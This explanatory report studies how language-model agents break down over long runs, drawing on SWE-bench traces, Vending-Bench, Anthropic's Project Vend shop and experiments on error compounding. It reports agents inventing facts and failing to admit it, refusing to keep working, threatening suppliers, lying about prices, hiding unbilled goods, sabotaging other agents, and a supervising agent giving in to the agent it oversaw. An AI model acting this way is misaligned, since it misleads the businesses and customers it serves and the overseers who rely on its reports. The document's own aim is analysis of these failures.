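Figures from Shu and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much of the link between repetition and failure comes from task difficulty. TraceProbe analyzed 2,500 runs, in which five combinations of model and harness each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It found search loops (long searches with no edit or test) in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of resolved ones. Search loops were also more common on harder tasks, appearing in 34.2% of runs on tasks that human experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 49.5% on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 67.6% on longer tasks.

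Shu and colleagues also give the number of resolved and failed runs at each difficulty level. Failed runs include more of the hard tasks, so if search loops depended only on difficulty level, they would appear in about 43% of resolved runs and 50% of failed ones. That gap is roughly 6 percentage points and the actual gap is 15, so the three broad levels account for about two fifths of the difference. The rest could come from the search loops themselves, from differences between the five combinations, or from differences in difficulty within a level, since a task that takes an expert 16 minutes is in the same level as one that takes 55.

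Search loops involve no edits, so they are not failed repairs. TraceProbe's nearest equivalent to a fix loop is tool oscillation, in which the agent keeps returning to one file after edits that failed or that it later overwrote. This appeared in 8.8% of failed runs and 5.0% of resolved ones, and it too became more common on harder tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, oscillation was somewhat more common in resolved runs, but it occurred in only about 64 of the 1,330 runs, so the reversal may be chance. Search loops were more common in failed runs on both benchmarks.

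The experiment with SWE-agent-LM-32B is more informative about cause than any of these comparisons, because the researchers changed the amount of repetition and kept the model and tasks the same. If repetition had been causing many of the failures, the resolve rate should have gone up. The result is good evidence that repeated commands are mostly a symptom, at least in this fairly weak model. It is much weaker evidence about fix loops, because the harness only forced the agent to choose a different command. It gave the agent no reason to doubt its diagnosis, and the agent could comply by trying another patch for the wrong cause.

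In some runs, continued repair clearly did damage. Bouzenia and Pradel describe one in which RepairAgent had a correct patch by its sixth step, then submitted an empty fix by mistake while trying to refine it. Although the agent had just written that all the tests passed, it now wrote that the previous fixes had not worked and the bug was still there. The confusion lasted until step 38. The task can't have been too hard for this agent, since it had already found a correct patch.

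Some wrong diagnoses never lead to a loop. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only a small change to one file but that none of the 19 agents resolved. In 10 of them, the best agent misjudged where or how broadly to change the code, often treating a symptom instead of its cause. One bug in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The human fix changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. The agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four other files that control the display. Across these tasks, the agents' patches passed the tests the agents had written, so they had no failure to learn from and no reason to try again.

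## Escalation after a misread delivery in Vending-Bench

The coding agents described so far kept working on the code, even when they were repairing the wrong part of it, but an agent in a spiral abandons its task. Some of the best-documented spirals come from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine for weeks or months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson (2025) introduced it to measure whether an agent can stay coherent over a long run. They founded Andon Labs, which studies AI agents by having them run simulated and real businesses. Each part of running the vending machine is easy, so when an agent fails, the difficulty of a single step is unlikely to be the reason.

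### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the machine. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine, orders products by email and decides on prices. It can't physically operate the machine, so it sends written instructions to a sub-agent, a second model that stands in for a human helper. The sub-agent can move products from storage into the machine, collect the cash, change prices and list the machine's contents.

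When the agent writes to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply using information about the company from the web. If the agent places a proper order, the products arrive a few days later, and the agent receives an email notification that they are in storage. A formula calculates each day's sales from the price, weekday, season and weather.

Simulated time passes only when the agent uses a tool. Each use takes between 5 minutes and 5 hours, depending on the tool, and a separate tool skips to the next morning. If the model writes a message without calling a tool, the harness sends "Continue on your mission by using your tools" and calls the model again, whereas Codex would end the run.

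The context holds only the most recent 30,000 tokens of the history. The harness doesn't summarize older text, but the agent can save notes to a scratchpad and two databases. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each of nine models. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the task ran the machine for five hours through a chat window. The score is the final net worth, which is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold products.

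| Model | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold | Mean day sales stopped | Mean day context filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
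| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 0 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

These models are all obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest. The differences between runs of the same model are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, yet it sold nothing in at least one run. Five other models also had at least one run with no sales. There was only one human run, so it can't show how much people would vary. The participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they repeated the task, but that is only their own estimate.

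### The mistake behind most of the failures

The models reacted to trouble in very different ways, but Backlund and Petersson found that it usually began with the same small mistake. After ordering products, the agent gets a confirmation email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumes that the products have arrived, but in the simulation they may arrive later in the day. When the agent tells the sub-agent to restock the machine, the sub-agent reports an error because the products aren't in storage yet.

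The error is accurate and harmless. The agent only has to wait for the email announcing the delivery or check storage again later. Instead, it treats the error as a sign that something has broken or that someone has cheated it, and tries to solve that problem.

On that first morning, a late delivery, a faulty storage system and a dishonest supplier would all produce the same error. Waiting until the next day would help tell these causes apart, because late products would turn up, unlike stolen ones. The agents that spiraled rarely checked again. Like the agent that never checked whether it was already the administrator, they acted on an assumption that one simple check would have corrected.

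### How Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to report a crime

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet, and it couldn't stock the machine. The situation seemed urgent because the agent wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. The actual condition was ten days without paying the fee, and later in the run the agent still counted $476 in its account, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

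By message 190, the agent was searching the web for emergency contacts and a way to reach the company's executives, although the simulation has no executives or support team. Three messages later, it wrote to an "Executive Team" that there was a critical system failure and that it had exhausted every other channel. At message 245, with less than 24 hours left before the supposed deadline, it sent a final notice that the business was closing.

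That notice had no effect because the simulation gave the agent no way to stop operating, as the founders explained in *Reality*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. The next $2 fee left the account as usual. The agent had been paying this fee since the first day, but it now believed that the business was closed and shouldn't be paying fees. At message 311, it sent an emergency notice about unauthorized charges, and at message 359, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI.

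The founders had not programmed any reply from the FBI either. When the harness sent its usual prompt to continue, the agent refused, saying the business was dead and it had surrendered all assets to the FBI. At message 411, it wrote a fake entry in a federal crime database, listing $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". It then announced that the business was physically impossible under the laws of the universe. By message 471, its reply was a bracketed note saying that it was silent, and the last message of the run, number 1,076, is blank.

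The agent drew each premise from its own earlier messages or conclusions. It believed the business had closed because it had said so in an email, and this made an ordinary fee look like theft. It concluded that the FBI controlled the assets from its own report to the FBI, which nobody had answered. Meanwhile, it received no replies and saw little except small regular charges, as would an agent running a healthy business that had written to people who don't exist.

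The business apparently lost only $24 before the agent gave up on it. That amount equals twelve daily fees, and the remaining $476 matches the lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run.

A host of the podcast suggested that the repeated charge drove the escalation, because the model tried to quit and then saw $2 disappear thirty times. Thirty is too high, since the agent had counted only twelve charges at message 411, some of them from before the closure. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by replaying the run without the charges. In the closest experiment, Backlund and Petersson set the daily fee to zero for a different model, GPT-4o mini, and its sales did not increase. The agent tended to get stuck skipping to the next day over and over without trying to sell anything. An agent can therefore stop working without a recurring charge, though the charge may still be necessary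 for it to conclude that someone is stealing from it.

In another Sonnet run, the agent had not understood how to stock the machine and blamed the poor sales on the location. It began to research permits for a new spot, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings about other sites and business models. Although these steps were less strange than the report to the FBI, the agent was again acting on an explanation it had not checked. Moving is a reasonable response to a bad location, but the machine would still have been empty at a new site.

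### Shrinking deadlines and missing tool calls

Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the case that Backlund and Petersson consider the clearest and most worrying. The agent checked its storage once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier, Adrian Everett, had taken its money and sent nothing. The products arrived later, but the agent didn't check again.

The agent wrote to Everett every day. The first emails gave 30 days' notice of legal action, but the deadlines shrank until one email gave Everett one second to pay. The agent was then demanding $30,926.50, which included a $272.50 refund, $154 in fees for 77 days at $2 a day, and at least $30,500 for the destruction of the business. Much later in the run, after 124 days, the total was $54,520.50, which is the same refund plus $248 in daily fees and $54,000. The agent seems to have kept correct accounts for months of simulated time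 while acting on a false premise, so its trouble was not a general loss of competence.

The agent sent some of its last demands to the wrong recipient, the sub-agent whose job was to stock the machine. It told this sub-agent to prepare a "total nuclear legal intervention", with a court filing and a press campaign. The products were in storage, and a plain request to restock would probably have restarted sales.

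The o3-mini run with the lowest score also began with the agent assuming that products in transit had arrived. The agent then went looking for someone to resolve the problem. Later, instead of calling the waiting tool in the required format, it wrote a sentence saying that it was using the tool to advance to the next day. The harness acts only on correctly formatted calls, so it prompted the agent to continue, and the agent wrote nearly the same sentence again. This repeated for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

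Time in the simulation passes only when the agent uses a tool, so presumably no time passed during all of those messages, no new day began, and no email could arrive. The agent was in effect saying that it would wait, which was sensible, but it never did.

Most of the loop detectors described earlier would have missed this run because they compare tool calls, and the run contained none. OpenHands has a rule for several agent messages in a row without user input, but Vending-Bench sends its prompt to continue as a user message, which would probably reset the count every time. A simpler rule that counts messages since the last valid tool call would have caught the problem within a few steps.

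Gemini 1.5 Pro also failed to realize that its orders had not arrived, and it gave up. At message 1,729, it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, although it still had about half of its starting balance. It could have corrected this error with one call to the tool that shows the account.

### The run that recovered

Some agents got back to work after a breakdown. Backlund and Petersson give the example of a run by Gemini 2.0 Flash. By message 245, the agent had declared that the business had failed and that it could not continue. More than 700 messages later, it was still answering the automatic prompt with complaints about its existence and pleas for something to do. It then began writing about itself as a character in a story. What such language indicates about a model is a separate question.

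In the story, the character notices an email and reluctantly opens the inbox. Around message 1,081, the agent reread a delivery email and this time noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to restock the machine. That attempt had failed because the products hadn't arrived yet, and now they had. The agent asked the sub-agent to restock, and the machine made some sales.

The agent therefore had the evidence for some time before using it. The delivery email alone was compatible with the belief that restocking didn't work, but the fact that the error came before the delivery explained the error and implied that the same command would now succeed. To recover, the agent also had to act on the environment again. If it had reached the right conclusion but kept replying without a tool call, as o3-mini did, the machine would have stayed empty.

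One run can't show how often agents recover this way, or whether the switch to storytelling helped. The agent may just have needed many chances before it reread the email. But the step that worked was ordinary, and a harness could prompt it directly by showing the current storage list to an agent that has stopped working.

### Whether a full context causes the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson argue against two ways a full context could cause the agent to break down: the agent might lose important facts when they drop out of the 30,000-token window, or the model might reason less well when it has to read a lot of text. Their test concerns only the second. In the abstract, they suggest that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits, but in the analysis they conclude only that growing input length can't be the sole explanation.

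The paper's main evidence against growing input as the cause is the comparison in the last two columns of the table above. If growing input were the cause, sales should stop while the context is still filling up. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the context was full, with an average delay of 51 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167.

That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and took 111 days to fill its context. The correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean results are identical to its lowest, which suggests that its figures come from a single run.

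A correlation of 0.81 would not show that a full context causes the failures either. Both columns count simulated days, so a model that does little each day will tend to fill its context later and stop selling later. With so few models, neither number is strong evidence.

The averages also mix runs that went well with runs that broke down. If a run goes well until the message limit, its sales stop only when the run ends. The human's sales stopped on day 67 for the same reason, because the session ended then. Sonnet's 102-day average includes both kinds of run, so some of the 51-day delay comes from runs in which nothing went wrong. Several other models have short delays, at 2 days for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A proper test of the explanation would need the day of the first mistake in each run and the state of the context on that day.

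Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence for Backlund and Petersson's view. Its sales stopped on day 8 on average, 24 days before its context was full. Until the context is full, no emails have dropped out of it, so a missing email can't be why an agent loses track of a delivery.

Vending-Bench also tested GPT-4o mini with different context window sizes. Agents with 10,000 tokens did better than those with 30,000, and agents with 60,000 did worse. This counts against the idea that the agents failed because they forgot too much, since a larger window should then have helped. If anything, it suggests that something about having more text in context did harm. But the direction of the effect is uncertain, because the experiment used one weak model with very uneven results (only two of its five runs in the standard setup made money).

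The agents' notes don't support the forgetting explanation much either. GPT-4o mini used its note-taking tools about equally often at every window size. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad each day and never read it back.

None of these comparisons measures what the context contains. A 30,000-token window can hold completely different text on day 60 than on day 50. While the business runs normally, much of the text comes from the environment, such as sales figures, supplier emails and storage lists. Once the agent starts sending emergency notices, its own claims take up more of the window, and each new one pushes out older text.

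In the run where the agent tried to contact the FBI, 685 messages followed its refusal to continue. If those messages averaged 44 tokens, they filled the 30,000-token context window and pushed out everything from before the refusal. At perhaps 30 tokens for each prompt and reply, o3-mini's 650 exchanges would take up about 20,000 tokens, or two-thirds of the window. Both agents had enough memory in the usual sense, but it held mostly their own earlier statements.

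The prompt to continue did nothing to change this. Sonnet received it hundreds of times, but it never included the date, the account balance or the contents of the storage. Because Sonnet believed its business was dead, it treated the instruction to use its tools as a demand to do the impossible. A prompt that listed the products in storage would have directly contradicted this false belief, but Backlund and Petersson didn't try one.

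The paper gives fair evidence that a growing context is not the whole explanation, but it leaves open whether the context's contents are. It can't show that the agents' earlier false statements caused the later ones, because the original misunderstanding might have produced the whole series even if the model had seen none of its earlier emails. Separating these two explanations requires experiments that edit the context, such as those on self-conditioning.

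### What newer models do

Andon Labs replaced the benchmark in November 2025 with *Vending-Bench 2*, a year-long version of the same business in which a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The environment is less forgiving. Suppliers may overcharge or deliver something other than what they promised, deliveries can come late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can ask for refunds at any time. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year.

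Much better models still do well in Vending-Bench. GPT-6 Astra led a September 2026 version of the ranking with an average of $15,515, from the same $500 start. In the newest results, from November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short item by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 about a post by Andon Labs.

Such breakdowns now seem rare among strong models. On the Latent Space podcast, the founders said that earlier models "crashed out earlier" and that current ones survive the full year all the time. They gave no count, but the published scores support the claim. GPT-6 Astra's average comes from five runs, with a reported spread of $1,074. If one of the five had ended near its starting balance, even the standard error would be at least $3,700. By the same calculation, none of the top ten models in the September ranking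 could have had such a run.

The scores don't rule out milder cases, in which an agent earns well for months, then gets stuck but keeps its earnings. However, Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. In 2025, every model's daily tool use had dropped noticeably after about 120 days.

This progress is partly due to changes in the benchmark. The new version has better tools for notes and reminders, and its instructions prevent some of the old misunderstandings. They state that storage will register orders automatically when they arrive, that the company will provide no additional support, and that only the final bank balance counts. An agent with these instructions has less reason to search for a support team. But late deliveries are now part of the test, and a model that treated every one as a crime would be very unlikely to finish the year with $15,000.

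Weaker models can still do very badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) includes a score of $35 for the older Grok 4.3, well below the starting balance. We can't tell from a low score alone whether an agent spiraled or just traded badly.

The run reports from 2026 are mostly about misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept products that a supplier had never billed it for. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs in which it competed with other agents. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and was less profitable.

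Models still frequently misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the agent's context or the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up. An agent that lies in this sense understands the state of its business and is pursuing its goal dishonestly. Haiku, by contrast, apparently believed its accusations against its supplier and gained nothing from its threats.

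Grok 4.7's conduct does resemble the older spirals in one way, which is that an early decision could carry over into later work. When suppliers sent it duplicate shipments by mistake, it hid them and wrote this into its notes as a policy. Notes can bring an agent's earlier decisions back into its context long after the original events have dropped out, and a mistaken belief could persist the same way.

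Agents still act on mistaken or untested beliefs, but these now tend to make them cautious or careless instead of frantic. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 finished only twelfth in November 2026, with $9,628. It recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details of the paper. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a setup, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly, paying about 40% more for the same products. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks only partly explains the low score.

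Fable 5.2 was partly right, since it was in a simulation whose designers had arranged for suppliers to fail. But the suspicion did little to help it run the business. A supplier's collapse looks the same whether it is a test or bad luck, and the agent needs another supplier either way. An agent can also use the suspicion to excuse bad conduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier model in the same series that considered withholding a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

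A closer parallel to the misread delivery comes from a real café in Stockholm that Andon Labs lets an AI agent manage. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) recounts how the team asked the agent, by then a GPT model, to justify the café's opening hours. The agent found no sales outside those hours in the records and concluded that the hours were ideal, though the café had never been open at any other time. As with the empty storage room, the agent treated an absence as evidence without considering whether there could have been anything to find yet. Opening earlier for a week would have tested its conclusion.

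## Project Vend: losing track of reality in a real shop

In Project Vend, which began in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent in Vending-Bench that had misread a delivery could write hundreds of messages without anyone correcting it, but the shop had real customers who could point out the model's mistakes. People did correct the model, though in the best-known episode the corrections may have made things worse.

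### The shop and its agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the first report on the experiment, covers about a month of trading. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, though nobody told Claudius this. Its email tool couldn't send real emails.

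Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they built the first version in about three days, using almost the same code as Vending-Bench, minus the simulated parts. The full history of the shop would not have fit in the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes.

Claudius's instructions described it as "a digital agent" for which humans at Andon Labs could do physical work. They also identified it as the owner of the vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office" at a street address, details that would have suited a human shopkeeper just as well.

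Claudius tended to invent details. For a time, it directed customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. This was bad for business, but Anthropic doesn't report that it led to stranger behavior.

### March 31 and April 1, 2025

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking plans with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius became hostile and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

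The exchange continued overnight. Claudius claimed that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. From then on, it wrote as if it were human.

On the morning of April 1, Claudius announced it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or make a delivery. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

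At some point Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It wrote in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered, but notes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive and that Claudius had discovered some of them. For example, Claudius was told it was communicating by email, but it was using Slack. Anthropic also says the episode illustrates how unpredictable models can be in "long-context settings". The length of the context may therefore have contributed, but Anthropic doesn't say how much text was in the context at the time or compare the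 episode with a run that had less. It would be more informative to restart the agent many times from the point just before it mentioned Sarah and count how often it made similar claims, but Anthropic doesn't describe doing this.

### Why correction didn't help

The Vending-Bench agents misunderstood a real error message, whereas Claudius made up its conversation with Sarah. Those agents could have resolved the matter by waiting a day. Waiting wouldn't have helped Claudius, and the closest equivalent would have been to search its messages for one from her.

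A list of the products in storage might have brought the simulated agents back to work. But Claudius became more hostile when an employee who knew the facts directly contradicted it, which makes it less certain that a harness can end a spiral by showing the agent the truth. However, a storage list is a neutral record, while the employee worked for the company whose conduct was in dispute. Claudius's context already contained an agreement with Sarah, so the denial could have looked like a supplier going back on its word.

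It's also possible that the corrections did no harm. Claudius's behavior became more extreme after the first correction and again after the second, but it might have done so anyway.

Correcting the agents usually worked, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines and more than 500 users. The agents sometimes gave customers false information, such as the wrong status for an order, but they usually apologized and corrected themselves when someone objected. A reminder about profit could also stop a run of bad decisions. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, held a sale that offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent calculated that it owed goods worth about $493,345 and had $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for help and eventually canceled the orders.

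The report also describes a GPT-5 agent that said it used a script to fill a shopping cart on Amazon, though it had no such script. When an Andon Labs employee asked about it, the agent described how the script logged in, then gave its name and listed its inputs. When the employee threatened to shut the system down, the agent offered to stop using the script and moved on to the next order, without admitting that the script had never existed.

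Claudius's story about the contract may have started the same way, as a supporting detail in an argument about its dealings with Andon Labs. To have attended a signing in person, Claudius would need a body, and with a body it could also deliver snacks. This is speculation, but it would explain how a dispute over restocking turned into a claim to be human without any further event.

Such a claim doesn't always escalate. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal tested the original version of Claudius in its newsroom, again with Sonnet 3.7. One morning a journalist looked for cash beside the machine because Claudius had said it left some there for her. The newspaper reports many other problems with the agent, but no identity crisis.

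### Recovery through a false explanation

In Vending-Bench, one Gemini agent recovered by rereading a real email and noticing its date. Claudius also used a real date, but the rest of its explanation was false. Still, the explanation resolved the contradiction between Claudius's claim to be a person and the evidence from its instructions and customers that it wasn't. If someone had tampered with it, Claudius could account for both and go back to work without defending its earlier claims. Nobody knows whether it would have found another way to recover if this had happened on April 2.

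After Claudius returned to normal work, its notes still contained the invented meeting, which it could read about weeks later and take for a fact. An overseer who watched only its behavior would have concluded that Claudius had realized its mistake. A return to normal work is therefore weak evidence that an agent's beliefs are correct again.

"Spiral" describes the episode fairly well up to that point. A false belief led to a threat, then to a claim of physical presence, and finally to a stream of emails to security. The word fits less well than it does for the agent that reported its $2 fee to the FBI, because Claudius was still talking about its task, restocking and deliveries, until the last stage. It also isn't clear that the claim to be human followed from the belief in Sarah.

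A single case shows that an agent can behave like this in a real business, but not how often agents do. The customers were also unusual because they were Anthropic employees who had been trying to make Claudius misbehave from the start.

### Phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. A separate agent, Clothius, designed and sold T-shirts and other custom goods.

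The shop did much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers a fixed procedure one of the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before answering, whereas it had previously just promised something. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the answers were more realistic. The procedure also brought outside information into the context before Claudius made a claim.

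Anthropic describes no second identity crisis. It changed the models, the tools and the instructions in overlapping steps, so it's impossible to tell which change helped, or whether the first crisis was a rare event.

The remaining failures were mostly cases of gullibility. Claudius and its new manager agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In both cases, the agents backed down as soon as someone explained the problem. Claudius was harder to correct when it held a vote on a name for the manager and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected manager. The people running the experiment had to take back control.

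### The manager that agreed with everything

The manager was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which Anthropic introduced as CEO to make Claudius focus more on profit. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it in their own Slack channel. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop the full price of the item. Anthropic suspects the business may have started making money despite Seymour's management.

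Axel Backlund of Andon Labs described to Latent Space how the supervision failed. Seymour would start out strict, Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would allow an exception. After enough messages, the two held the same view. Because they ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, as Anthropic points out, an overseer like Seymour provides only a limited second opinion.

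The newsroom test shows how this can undo a safeguard. In the second week, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour in place, a reporter gave Claudius forged board minutes that suspended both Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales, and Claudius passed them on. According to the Wall Street Journal, Seymour "went into a tailspin", discussed the decision with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

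Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had lost track of its goals because its context had filled up. The same reporter had needed more than 140 messages to persuade the older version that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, which fits this explanation. But more messages also gave the reporter more chances to find an argument that worked, and convincing forgeries might have fooled an agent with a nearly empty context too.

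### Conversations that went on all night

The people running the shop sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Seymour had been talking all night and had drifted to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange that Anthropic published, Seymour celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" on four continents. Claudius repeated these phrases in capital letters and added its own list, which included 27 notes about the journey.

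Both agents called their messages final, but each message gave the other agent something to answer. Any limits the system had on such exchanges evidently didn't end the conversation before morning.

This was more drift than spiral, since no particular mistake seems to have set it off. It may also have been possible outside a shop. Anthropic compares it to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" in its documentation for Claude 4, and a host of the podcast recalled that copies of Claude left to talk to each other in tests had also ended up exchanging emojis and remarks about silence.

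A CEO agent running Claude Sonnet 4 went into a spiral in an Andon Labs deployment. Customers had asked for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled by hand, and the staff didn't respond for some time. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was blocked and that it had waited more than 30 minutes. It then called the blockage permanent and declared that the payment system had been annihilated. As with the late deliveries in Vending-Bench, the agent took the absence of a result as proof that none would come. It also created many useless notes and tasks in the same alarmed language, which gave it more alarming text to read.

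Andon Labs reports that this kind of language grows over time as models interact with each other or with their own output. In extreme cases, the agents become so preoccupied with the supposed emergency that they stop using their tools efficiently. However, Andon Labs saw no agent seize power as its talk of empires and nuclear authority might suggest.

Lukas Petersson suggested on Latent Space that after the agents talk for a few hours, the context "fills up with them rather than the external things", and they fall back on being the helpful assistants they were trained to be. The first part of this hypothesis fits Andon Labs' observation that agents were consistently wordier and less professional with each other than with customers, though they might just use a different tone with colleagues. Adding real sales figures to the channel every few messages would help separate these explanations,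 but neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic reports trying it. Anthropic says more forceful prompting eventually stopped the nightly conversations.

### Later agents

Andon Labs also tested language models as the controllers of a household robot similar to a robot vacuum. In one test, the robot's battery was running down and it had to return to a charger that wasn't working. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of text about an "existential loop", including a musical about its failure to dock. The founders told Latent Space in 2026 that they had repeated the test with later models, which reacted similarly but much less strongly.

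They also said that Claudius and Seymour, now running on a newer Sonnet model, had divided the work sensibly, with Seymour handling new projects and Claudius everyday requests. Misunderstandings still happened. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius was already checking out and didn't see the message in time, so its cheerful report of the purchase appeared right below Seymour's instruction. Seymour treated this as the third act of disobedience and announced a talk about Claudius's job.

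A mistake of that kind can escalate. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions for one piece of software without telling them about each other. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With some models in some situations, one agent ended up locking the others out, but nearly all runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents left messages explaining their instructions and asked a human to decide.

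## Whether past mistakes in the context cause new ones

Researchers test whether old mistakes cause new ones by changing the history a model reads and keeping everything else the same. Most of these tests have used tasks far simpler than running a shop.

### If every step were equally reliable

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out how long a task can be if the agent is to finish it with probability *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives

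*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a 50% chance of success (*s* = 0.5), the agent can attempt a task of about 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and about 693 steps at *p* = 0.999. Raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets it attempt a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that real runs depart from this model in both directions. Agents often repair their mistakes, and some steps matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that only *k* of the *n* tokens in a text are key decisions, with a high error rate *e*₁, while the rest have a much lower rate *e*₂. The chance of a correct text is then about (1 − *e*₁)ᵏ(1 − *e*₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If *k* grows more slowly than *n*, long outputs are much more likely to be correct than the simple formula implies. The paper bases this argument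 on other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Other results are worse than the simple model predicts. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine mostly older models follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of chains with 8 links. If *p* were constant, it would have succeeded on about 76% of chains with 16 links (0.87²), but it succeeded on only 13%. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts per length. Even with so few attempts, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

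In Mittal's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Some of that fall may not reflect new mistakes. In one task, the model tracks account balances, and a wrong balance at step 5 can make the answer at step 20 wrong even if every later calculation is right. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that an error at one step raises the probability of an error at the next, but this correlation could also arise because some stretches of a task are harder than others.

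### The running-sum experiment

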